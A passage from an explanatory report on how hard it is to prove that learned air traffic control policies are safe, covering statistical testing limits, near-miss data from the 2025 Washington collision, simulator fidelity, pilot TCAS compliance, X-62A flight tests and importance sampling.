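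Training only on critical events, the obvious remedy, requires someone to decide which events count. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may not be enough. The system also needs near misses, so that training can compare what led to the penalty with what avoided it. Much of a crash recording is also uninformative because it covers the time before anything dangerous happens.

A program that searches for critical moments faces the same imbalance. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing methods tend either to be too cautious or to overlook dangerous events. Suppose one moment in a million is critical, and a filter catches 99% of critical moments but wrongly flags one ordinary moment in a thousand. The filter will raise about a thousand false alarms for each critical moment it catches.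 But the flagged data is about a thousand times richer in critical moments than the original data, so a second filter faces less of an imbalance. Bai and colleagues propose enriching the data in stages like this.

Filtering raises the share of critical events in a dataset but doesn't add any. Lu and colleagues could train on the hardest tenth of their driving data because that tenth still contained thousands of miles. With two emergencies in 20 million flights, even a perfect filter would find only two. A developer who needs more has to create them, for instance by crowding a simulator with traffic, as the Delft researchers did.

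### Three billion hours without an accident

If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives

np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not occurred in n trials, its probability is, by the rule of three, no higher than about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the probability were higher, n trials would pass without the event less than 5% of the time.

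The rule applies to testing a learned response as well as to testing a whole system. To show that a policy mishandles no more than 1% of radio failures, a developer needs about 300 failures, all of which the policy handled correctly. If there are only two and the policy handles both correctly, the formula (1 − p)² = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 78% on the share it would mishandle.

The usual target for a whole system is much stricter. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this number as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the system is probably only one of many critical systems on board. The requirement formally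 left out software faults, but they see no good reason to exempt software where engineers quantify other risks.

By the rule of three, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log those hours, and all the world's jets, which now fly 75 million hours a year, would need about 40. A single failure in that time, even one due to bad luck, would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Showing only that a new system causes no more collisions than the present rate of one in 650 million hours would still take nearly 2 billion hours, or 26 years of the world's jet traffic.

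Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, they calculated how long a test would have to run before the first failure was likely to appear. It would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

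They also considered whether developers could test for a shorter time, fix each bug as it appeared, and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the six programs they examined ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

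Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so later fixes tend to improve reliability less. In the command and control system data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also note that a fix can introduce a new fault, so records from before the fix are weaker evidence about the program after it. This problem is probably worse for a learned policy, because retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the one that prompted the retraining.

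This problem may be smaller for flow management, because Butler and Finelli show that testing takes less time when a system makes few decisions and a computer can test each one quickly. If a system made one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take about 1.3 years. They call such figures optimistic, because slow systems usually need more time per decision and someone has to judge whether each answer was right. Historical records would also limit the number of test cases. Ten years of hourly flow decisions provide fewer than 90,000 recorded situations, so even a perfect score on all of them would only bound the error rate at about one in 29,000.

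### What other evidence can add

The rule of three assumes that testers know nothing about the system beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior belief. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they find that the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another million is only about 0.1%. An observer must already have seen a billion clean hours to have a 50% chance of seeing another billion.

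A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would shorten the test, but that belief also needs evidence. In one published example, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe that conclusion before the test begins.

A developer's past success gives only limited grounds for confidence in its next product. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, the next product still has a 10% chance of missing its target. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini do not expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*,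 the safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

These arguments are about proof from operating experience alone. They don't settle whether engineers can get more from each hour of simulation by using rare-event sampling, which makes failures more frequent and then corrects the estimate to account for the increase.

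### How far driverless cars have come

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

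A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs far more test miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of detecting that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would require about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so the same test for injury rates would take 161 million miles.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million by now. But at the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely meet the standard. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 40 more years to reach 8.8 billion, although a growing fleet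 would get there sooner.

For less severe crashes, the evidence is already strong. Waymo (2026) analyzed more than 220 million miles and found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers. These results apply to the places where the cars drive, which are all urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

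The calculation in *Driving to Safety* was right about deaths, but driverless cars gathered useful evidence much faster than it might have suggested. They did so by carrying passengers, which is not an option for an unproven system that keeps airliners apart. Researchers also learned a lot from injuries and minor crashes, which are far more common than deaths. In aviation, the equivalent events are near misses.

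### Near misses as substitutes

Near misses are more common than collisions, so their rate can be assessed with less flight data. Suppose they are 1,000 times as common. A collision rate of one in a billion hours then corresponds to a near-miss rate of one in a million. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 million flight hours without a near miss, which a thousand aircraft flying around the clock could log in about four months.

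The saving depends on the ratio of 1,000, which someone has to measure and which has to stay the same under the new system. Measuring it requires collisions, which the records lack.

Near misses are easier to justify as training examples, because a policy can learn from an encounter without anyone knowing how often such encounters end in a collision. The records also contain enough of them for some purposes, such as Lincoln Laboratory's model of how aircraft move when they come near each other. But an encounter in which both crews saw each other doesn't show what happens when neither crew sees the other.

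Near Washington's Reagan National Airport, aircraft had been coming close to each other for years before the collision of January 2025. Homendy of the NTSB told FlightGlobal that "there clearly were indicators, where safety trending could occur". The investigation provides an unusually detailed test of that view, because investigators searched almost every database that might have held a warning. The table gives the number of close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters in several of them, from NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026):

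| Source | Period | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 600 feet horizontally and 400 vertically | Same | 210 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 vertically | Same | 85 |
| Radar: within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
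| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

The 15,214 encounters occurred during about 944,000 airline operations, or about one for every 62 operations. Many may have been legal, because the radar data doesn't show whether a pilot had agreed to keep clear by sight. All 85 of the closest encounters involved an arriving aeroplane.

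### What the Washington data could have predicted

The data showed where the danger was. Investigators mapped the encounters on the two helicopter routes and found several clusters, including one around the site of the later collision. The data also showed one of the causes. On the stretch of Route 4 that included the accident site, 49% of helicopter flights went above the altitude limit at least once. The helicopter that collided was at about 300 feet, where the limit was 200.

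Other measures understated the risk. TCAS instructions to climb or descend were less common near Washington than across the country, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But TCAS suppresses these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, to avoid nuisance alerts near the ground. The helicopters flew well below that height close to the airport, so the measure excluded the most dangerous encounters. The airliner's crew heard a general traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision but never received an instruction to manoeuvre.

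The definition of a near miss mattered just as much. Broderick reports in *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* that an FAA risk tool identified more than 800 Washington incidents for review in three years and classed none as a near midair collision. Yet the FAA's definition includes any encounter closer than 500 feet that creates a possibility of collision, and its radar archive held 348 encounters within that distance over about seven years. Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted and that no standard definition existed.

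Nobody routinely combined the radar data to look for patterns, either. The airline, the pilots' union and the controllers' union told investigators that their safety data had not revealed a heightened risk of such a collision. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB blames the FAA for not analysing the encounters sufficiently.

That criticism of the FAA is fair, but it doesn't show that the data could have predicted how likely a collision was. There was one collision to compare with the 85 closest encounters, and with a count that small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 15 to 1 in 3,400. Before the accident, the data contained no collisions, so the rule of three would have given only an upper limit of about 1 in 28.

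Investigators examined Washington so closely because a collision had happened there. If other airports had similar clusters of encounters but no collision, the clusters would be weaker predictors than they seem in hindsight. The NTSB's report doesn't show whether this is the case, because it doesn't compare the number of very close encounters at Washington with the number at other airports.

### Extrapolating from close to closer

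Extreme value methods try to estimate the chance of a collision without needing any collisions in the data. Engineers use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. For aircraft, an analyst keeps the encounters closer than some threshold and fits a curve to how quickly they become rarer as the distance shrinks. Under fairly general conditions, the share of them that come at least y feet closer than the threshold is approximately

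(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ controls how quickly the probability falls as encounters become more extreme. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, encounters cannot exceed a fixed limit.

The NTSB's counts allow a rough trial. On the two helicopter routes, 4,067 encounters came within 1,000 feet and 348 of those within 500 feet. Take 1,000 feet as the threshold, and count anything closer than 50 feet as a collision, so that y is 950. For each value of ξ, one can choose σ to match both counts exactly and then calculate the expected number of collisions over the whole period:

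| ξ | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38 |
| −0.20 | 5 |
| −0.25 | 1.1 |
| −0.30 | 0.0006 |

All four curves fit the two published counts exactly, but their predictions range from dozens of collisions to practically none. One collision happened, which makes ξ = −0.25 look right, but only in hindsight. An analyst with the exact distance of every encounter could estimate ξ much more precisely. Even so, changing ξ from −0.20 to −0.25 cuts the predicted number of collisions by nearly 80%.

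More data would not remove the main assumption, that the same process produces both moderate and extreme encounters. This is doubtful at Washington. The airliner was landing on runway 33, which took only about 7% of arrivals when traffic was landing to the north. The helicopter was above its altitude limit, and its crew had missed parts of two radio messages. Most of the encounters in the radar data probably involved at most one of these conditions. A curve fitted to all the encounters mainly describes the ordinary ones and may be badly wrong for the few that combined several conditions. An analyst could fit a separate curve to arrivals on runway 33, but would then have much less data.

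### When near misses are a good guide

Near misses are most useful when the same sequence of events, carried a little further, would be an accident. A helicopter route that repeatedly brings aircraft within a few hundred feet of an approach path is dangerous for the same reason whether they miss or collide. Nobody needs the exact ratio of collisions to near misses to decide to move such a route, as the FAA did along the river after the accident, but anyone using near misses as proof of safety does need it.

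The ratio can also change when the system changes. Records of near misses under human controllers reflect how those controllers make mistakes and recover from them. A learned policy might have fewer near misses but recover from them less often. Developers could cause this by rewarding the policy for reducing the number of near misses, since it might avoid many mild encounters and leave the severe ones. The Delft policy's more severe losses of separation in light traffic are slight evidence of this.

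Software can also fail without any near misses beforehand. A bridge under too much load may bend or crack before it collapses, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures tend to come from particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. A learned policy could keep every pair of aircraft 10 miles apart for years, then meet an unusual combination of wind, route and aircraft type and clear one aircraft through another's level. Counting near misses would have given no warning, so someone would have had to test that combination to find the failure in advance.

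## Can a simulator be trusted about events that have hardly ever happened?

Engineers have to simulate an unusual combination of wind, route and aircraft type if they want to test it before it occurs. They check a simulator by comparing it with recorded operations, but they have the fewest records of the rare situations in which they most need the simulator. They can compare simulated climbs with millions of real ones, but they might have only two recorded cases of a radio failure during a conflict.

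### How small errors add up

Suppose a simulator moves forward in six-second steps, and at each step its probabilities for what happens next differ slightly from the real ones. The total variation is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any outcome or group of outcomes. Let d be an upper limit on the total variation that holds in every situation and after every instruction.

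Now imagine the real flight and the simulated one running side by side. At each step they can stay identical with a probability of at least 1 − d, so after T steps they are still identical with a probability of at least (1 − d)^T. An event can happen in one and not the other only if they have parted. Its probability in the simulator therefore differs from its real probability by at most

1 − (1 − d)^T ≤ Td.

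Researchers call this kind of result a simulation lemma. The simpler limit, Td, is the traditional form. Lobel and Parr (2024) derived the tighter one in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

With d = 0.001 and T = 60, or six minutes of flight, Td is 0.06 and the tighter limit is 0.058. If the simulated chance of a collision is one in 10 million, the real chance could be anything from zero to about 6%, nearly 600,000 times the simulated chance. d would have to be below about 1.7 in a billion to guarantee that the real chance was no more than double the simulated one.

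Better mathematics can't tighten this guarantee, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches their limit exactly. In an air traffic version, two aircraft never collide in the simulator, but in reality each step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision that the simulator leaves out. After 60 steps, the chance of a collision is zero in the simulator and 5.8% in reality. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their work as a reason to improve how simulators learn instead of looking for a tighter limit.

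Training in the simulator can produce a policy that falls short of the best one by up to twice the error limit, because the simulator may overestimate how well the chosen policy performs and underestimate a better one.

These are worst cases, and a good simulator will usually do much better. A more useful guarantee is possible if its errors are small relative to each probability. If every probability at every step, however small, were within 1% of its real value, the probability of any event after 60 steps would be right to within a factor of 1.01^60, or about 1.8. But estimating a probability that precisely takes around 10,000 occurrences of the outcome. Project Bluebird's 20 million flights include too few emergencies for that, although they include enough slow climbs.

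### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose two aircraft will collide if a pilot takes more than 15 seconds to respond to an instruction. The simulator draws response times from a bell curve with an average of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, which makes the chance of such a delay about one in 3.5 million. In reality, one pilot in a thousand misses the call and takes a minute to respond. That raises the average from 5 seconds to 5.055, which nobody comparing averages would notice. But the chance of a delay over 15 seconds is now one in a thousand, about 3,500 times what the simulator assumes.

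*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) identifies the main weakness of rare-event estimates as their dependence on the extreme values, or tail, of each input. This weakness is more serious when the tail is heavy, meaning that values become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. An extreme result then usually comes from one enormous input that the records may not contain, whereas with light tails it usually comes from several moderately unusual inputs, and the records may contain plenty of those.

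A simulator can be trusted about some events that have never happened. An accident might require a climb among the slowest 1%, a wind forecast among the worst 1%, a pilot response among the slowest 1% and a controller's instruction among the latest 10%. If the four are independent, they coincide once in 10 million times. The records hold many examples of each, so the simulator could estimate the probability of the accident even if the records contain no such accident. If each of the four probabilities were 10% too high, the estimate would be only 46% too high.

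The simulator would be no help with an accident that has a single cause, occurs once in 10 million flights and is missing from the model. It would also misjudge the likelihood of the first accident if its four conditions tended to occur together, for example because a storm slowed climbs, made the forecast inaccurate and kept everyone busy.

### How the Bluebird team tests its twin

The Bluebird team is building an assurance case for its digital twin of London's airspace. An assurance case is a structured argument in which evidence supports specific claims, and those claims support a main claim. Here the main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended use in training and testing AI agents. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* divides the argument into four parts, covering the data, the twin's representation of the data, its predictions of flight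 paths and its connection to the agents.

The team compares the predicted paths with replayed traffic, the replayed traffic with the processed data, and the processed data with the real world. This makes it easier to find the source of an error, but the later checks can miss errors in the data. For example, the records sometimes show "descend now" when the controller said "descend when ready". The team corrects these entries by measuring on radar how long the pilot waited.

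Pepper and colleagues published results for the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in this airspace, during descent, the hardest part of a flight to predict. Using a week of traffic from July 2019, they compared the twin's most likely path with that of BADA, the standard performance model. The twin's average error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, compared with 23.0 for BADA. Its average error in rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA.

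That is a substantial improvement, but the remaining error is large. An aircraft that descended 566 feet per minute faster than predicted would be more than 1,000 feet too low after two minutes, and the vertical separation minimum is only 1,000 feet. The test week also falls within the three months covered by the model's training data, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would predict winter traffic or traffic in later years.

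In training, the twin draws paths at random, so the team also tests whether they vary as much as real ones. One test compares how long simulated and real 737-800 flights take to finish their descent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.158. This means that the share of descents finished within a given time differed by up to about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one would have to shift the simulated times to match the real ones, was 31.8 seconds.

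The team has not set a level at which the twin would fail these tests. For now, it checks whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model bring them closer. Neither check would reveal that the twin was missing rare, extreme values. Leaving out the one pilot in a thousand who takes a minute to respond would change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by at most 0.001. The framework also includes a proposed check that the real value falls within the middle 95% of predictions 95% of the time. This tests the frequency of one-in-20 surprises, but not of one-in-10-million ones.

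Another test used 31 exercises from the course that NATS gives its trainee controllers. For each exercise, the researchers had records of 32 runs by trainees in the college's simulator. They started the twin from the same positions, gave it the trainees' instructions at the same times and compared the aircraft's positions every six seconds. Instructors expected errors below limits of 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally to have a negligible effect on the conflicts. The average errors were well below both limits in all 31 exercises.

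Every result met that standard, but the standard is lenient. Each result is an average over every aircraft, moment and run, so it could hide one aircraft that strayed a long way. The framework therefore recommends checking the largest error along each path. The test also compares two simulators, the college's and a version of the twin that the team tuned to imitate it. It shows that an agent can take the same exercises as a trainee, but not that either simulator matches real traffic.

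The twin still differs from real operations in some known ways. It doesn't support holding patterns or instructions that take effect later, and it treats an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. The framework excludes emergency, military and police aircraft from the data. Pepper and colleagues want to generate events such as radio failures and airspace incursions automatically in future.

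The twin can already generate unusual traffic. A user describes it in words, and a language model turns the description into a scenario. In tests with up to 30 aircraft, GPT-5 met every basic requirement once a program had pointed out its mistakes. These scenarios give agents more practice, but they don't show how often such traffic occurs or how people would react to it.

The researchers do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is good enough even for training and testing, and they call the assurance case a map of the evidence they need. They would want stricter limits, a deliberate search for failures, and measures of the worst errors instead of the average ones before anyone used the twin in operations. They also warn that a twin and an agent could behave unexpectedly together even if each passes when tested alone.

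### Pilots who do not follow the advisory

Physics limits how fast a Boeing 737 can climb, but nothing similar limits what a pilot might do. Collision avoidance advisories provide some of the best data on how pilots behave, because each has a clear correct response and the aircraft's transponder can report the advisory to ground radar.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe. It found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds in more than nine million flight hours.

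They measured compliance in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the vertical speed the advisory requires, with some tolerance. Even ICAO's standard model pilot, who starts to respond after five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, can fail this test. If the aircraft was descending at 1,500 feet per minute and the advisory was to climb at 1,500, that pilot would need about 11 seconds to comply fully. Method B therefore requires only the vertical speed the model pilot could have reached by the time of the check.

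| Result | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, Method A | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Followed, Method B | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, Method B | 31.4% | 28.4% |

Pilots did worst with advisories to climb or descend. They followed at most 33% of these correctly, whichever method and time the researchers used. The share who went the wrong way is much less certain. The study's first edition put it at up to 22% for these advisories, as FlightGlobal reported, while the later Method B puts it at around 5%. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A overcounts wrong-way responses, but they would need data recorded on board to confirm this.

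Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of 62 if both crews comply and 8 if only one aircraft has it. For a rough estimate, suppose each crew independently follows its advisory 55% of the time, a crew that doesn't follow is no better than one without TCAS, and the risk is unchanged if neither follows. The risk would then fall by a factor of about 4, or about 17 if weak responses also count as following. The same radar data can therefore support very different estimates of safety, depending on how the simulator treats a slow or gentle climb.

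The equipment isn't always available, either. In two weeks of data on 122,068 airline flights, 0.6% flew for at least five minutes with TCAS set to give warnings but no instructions, and 1.4% had no working TCAS.

Some pilots may have had good reasons for not complying. American crews, for example, may disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear of it. Michalski and Drozdowski did not look into the pilots' reasons, but a simulator has to account for them, because a pilot who ignores advisories only when the other aircraft is in plain view is much less dangerous than one who ignores them at random.

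The July 2002 collision at Überlingen, which killed 71 people, happened because a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. A EUROCONTROL (2002) safety bulletin from that month described another conflict of this kind. A controller who was busy with a different problem told a Boeing 737 to descend when it was less than 5 nautical miles from an oncoming ATR 72 at the same level. A few seconds later, the ATR 72 received a TCAS advisory to descend as well. TCAS coordinates its advisories to send the two aircraft in opposite vertical directions, so the 737's crew would have received an advisory that contradicted the controller's instruction.

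A simulator that treats late instructions and pilots' disobedience as independent would badly underestimate how often they occur together. Suppose controllers are late in one conflict in a thousand, and pilots act against an advisory one time in a hundred. If these were independent, both would happen in one conflict in 100,000. But if a late instruction leads half of the pilots to act against the advisory, both happen in one conflict in 2,000, which is 50 times as often. To find the connection, someone has to look at cases where both went wrong, because separate records of controllers' timing and pilots' compliance wouldn't reveal it.

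Another option is to make the real system more predictable. Airbus offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews fly advisories correctly. If more aircraft had such functions, pilots' responses would vary less and be easier to model, but there is no equivalent yet for a pilot who mishears a controller.

### Training with a simulator that may be wrong

In randomised simulation, developers vary uncertain settings between exercises so that the policy has to work across a range of values. Sisask and colleagues did this with their cars' response to the controls.

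Randomisation depends on the range of values simulated. If pilots' response times stop at 15 seconds, the policy gets no practice with a pilot who takes a minute. If they run up to a minute and every value is equally likely, very slow pilots will be too common in training, and the policy will learn to turn aircraft far too early. Randomisation also can't supply a behaviour that nobody thought to include. And it may make a policy safer without showing how safe it is, since the real failure rate depends on how often each value occurs in actual flights.

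Another approach is to calculate a range of probabilities instead of one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) considers every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the simulator's and calculates the highest probability of the rare event under any of them.

In the example of the slow pilot, the chance of a response slower than 15 seconds was about one in 3.5 million under the bell curve. Suppose the engineers accept that the curve could be wrong by a tenth of a second, averaged over all pilots. In the worst case, the whole error falls on the slowest 2%, who take 15 seconds instead of about 10. The probability of a fatal delay then rises to about one in 50.

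This answer is honest but too pessimistic to be very useful. The twin's descent times were off by more than half a minute on the same measure, so an allowance of a tenth of a second is small. Engineers can reduce the worst case by ruling out some of the distributions, but they need evidence about slow pilots to do that.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

A third approach is to fly the policy in a real aircraft and correct the simulator where it was wrong. The best-known example is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. In 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In December 2022, agents from DARPA's programme and a separate Air Force programme flew the X-62A 12 times, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot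 fighter jet*.

The agents could control the jet, and the programme's manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results" in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The opponents and weapons in these first flights were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take over. The aircraft's safety system let engineers change the agents and fly them again within hours.

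DARPA's programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period, according to DefenseScoop (2024). They retrained the AI daily and updated the flight control laws overnight, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. By the end, the X-62A was dogfighting a crewed F-16 and coming within 2,000 feet of it. The published accounts don't separate corrections for the simulation gap from new features, so the line count is only a rough sign of the gap's size.

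Later flights combined this approach with randomised simulation. In the Have Remy project, agents for evading missiles trained in simple simulators with varied settings, and the best agents moved on to more detailed simulators. Test pilot students then watched the agents from a simulated cockpit. At least five agents reached the last stage, which consisted of about six live flights in the fall of 2025 (Aerospace America). Lockheed Martin, which took part, said that engineers tested updates in hours and used lessons from the flights to update the software (The Aviationist, 2026). In April 2026, an agent made 27 interceptions over eight flights using live data from an infrared sensor (DefenseScoop, 2026).

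*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained a policy in simulation to fly a much smaller aircraft into a target. The first real flights went badly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the policy or the system for locating the target was at fault. They replaced the target with a virtual one at a known position, and the aircraft then flew much as it had in simulation.

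Two of the differences they found had nothing to do with aerodynamics. In early flights, the policy received data 10 to 20 times a second, but it had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. Each simulated exercise had also ended when the aircraft reached the target. In real flights, the aircraft passed through the virtual target, a situation that had never come up in training, and sometimes turned sharply to find it again.

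An air traffic policy could have similar problems. It might train on complete, punctual radar updates and then receive late ones, or have to keep managing traffic past the point where its training exercises ended. A few hours of live data would probably expose such faults, because they affect every flight.

The X-62A shows that engineers can close this kind of gap quickly when they have a suitable aircraft and a pilot ready to take over. The three sets of flights, about 35 in total, are much weaker evidence about rare failures. Even if none had a serious failure, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 9% per flight. Engineers also kept changing the software, so most of the flights tested different versions, while the rule assumes they all tested the same one.

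Fighter tests also avoid much of what makes air traffic hard to simulate. The agent controls its own aircraft, and every second of flight provides data on how it responds. In air traffic control, pilots carry out the controller's instructions, and their most dangerous responses might not appear in years of live data. Engineers could stage radio failures and conflicting instructions with real crews in flight simulators and measure how they respond. But crews who know they are in a test may be more alert than crews on an ordinary night flight, so the tests could miss the slowest responses.

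## How much time does simulation save in validation?

A simulator runs faster than real time and needs no crews, so engineers can test a policy on far more encounters than anyone could stage. How much time this saves depends on how rare the failures are, how well the engineers choose the runs, and how much of the work people must do, since a faster computer doesn't shorten that part.

### Counting failures one by one

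The simplest method is to run the simulator many times and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, n runs produce about np failures, and the count typically varies by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(np), which falls to 10% after about 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent rule that estimating a probability of 10^(−r) to within 10% takes 10^(r+2) runs.

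For a failure with a probability of one in 10 million, that means a billion runs. Suppose each run covers 10 minutes of flight and the simulator works at 200 times real time, the top speed of the Bluebird twin. Each run then takes three seconds, and a billion runs take about 95 years on one machine or five weeks on 1,000. At 50 times real time, the speed Pepper and colleagues report for a single sector, 1,000 machines would need more than four months.

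Simulation still saves a lot of time compared with real flights. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take the world's jets about 40 years to fly. A thousand machines running at 200 times real time could simulate those hours in about 20 months. But engineers change a policy many times during development, and they would have to restart the test after each change.

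Engineers can also count an event that is more common than a collision. Tests of collision avoidance systems usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of these events are actual collisions, so counting them cuts the number of runs needed at least tenfold. They note that measuring a near mid-air collision probability of one in a billion would still take billions of simulated encounters.

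### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures happen more often. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular run x in the realistic simulator, and q(x) its probability in an altered simulator that produces more failures. After n runs of the altered simulator, the estimated probability of failure is

(1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

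I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ended in a failure and 0 if it didn't. The weight W corrects for the alteration. If the altered simulator makes a run 1,000 times too common, a failure in that run counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

The accident in the previous section requires a slow climb, a bad wind forecast and a slow pilot, each with a probability of 1%, and a late instruction, with a probability of 10%. All four coincide once in 10 million runs. If the engineers make each one occur in about 32% of runs, all four coincide about once in 100 runs, and each failure has a weight of about 1/100,000. In 10,000 runs there are then about 100 failures, and the formula puts the accident's probability at one in 10 million, to within about 10%. This takes about eight hours on one machine instead of 95 years.

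The saving is this large only because every failure has the same weight, which is an ideal case. In the perfect version, every run would fail and every weight would equal the probability of failure. But *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out that constructing this version requires knowing the probability of failure, which is what the engineers are trying to estimate.

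In practice, engineers have to guess how the system will fail. Suppose the policy also has an unrelated fault that is equally rare, so that the true probability of failure is one in 5 million. The altered simulator doesn't make this fault more common, and 10,000 runs have only about a one-in-1,000 chance of including it. The estimate will almost always be half the true value, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If the fault did appear in a run with none of the four conditions, that run would have a weight of about 4, and the estimate would jump to about one in 2,500. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they would average out to the right answer over many repetitions, but hardly any single estimate would be close to it.

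Katz and colleagues also warn that a good altered distribution can be hard to choose. They recommend the cross-entropy method, which improves the distribution after each batch of runs by shifting the sampling toward those that failed or came closest to failing. The method helps with failures that give some warning, but much less with a fault like the one above.

Long runs also make the estimate less reliable, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. A 10-minute run with six-second steps has 100 step weights. If they are all 1.05, the run's weight is about 130, and if they are all 0.95, it is about 0.006. A few runs with huge weights can then dominate the estimate, even if there are many others. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) write that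 existing methods do not scale to long sequences of decisions in large state spaces, and propose a distribution that adapts to the system's current state.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

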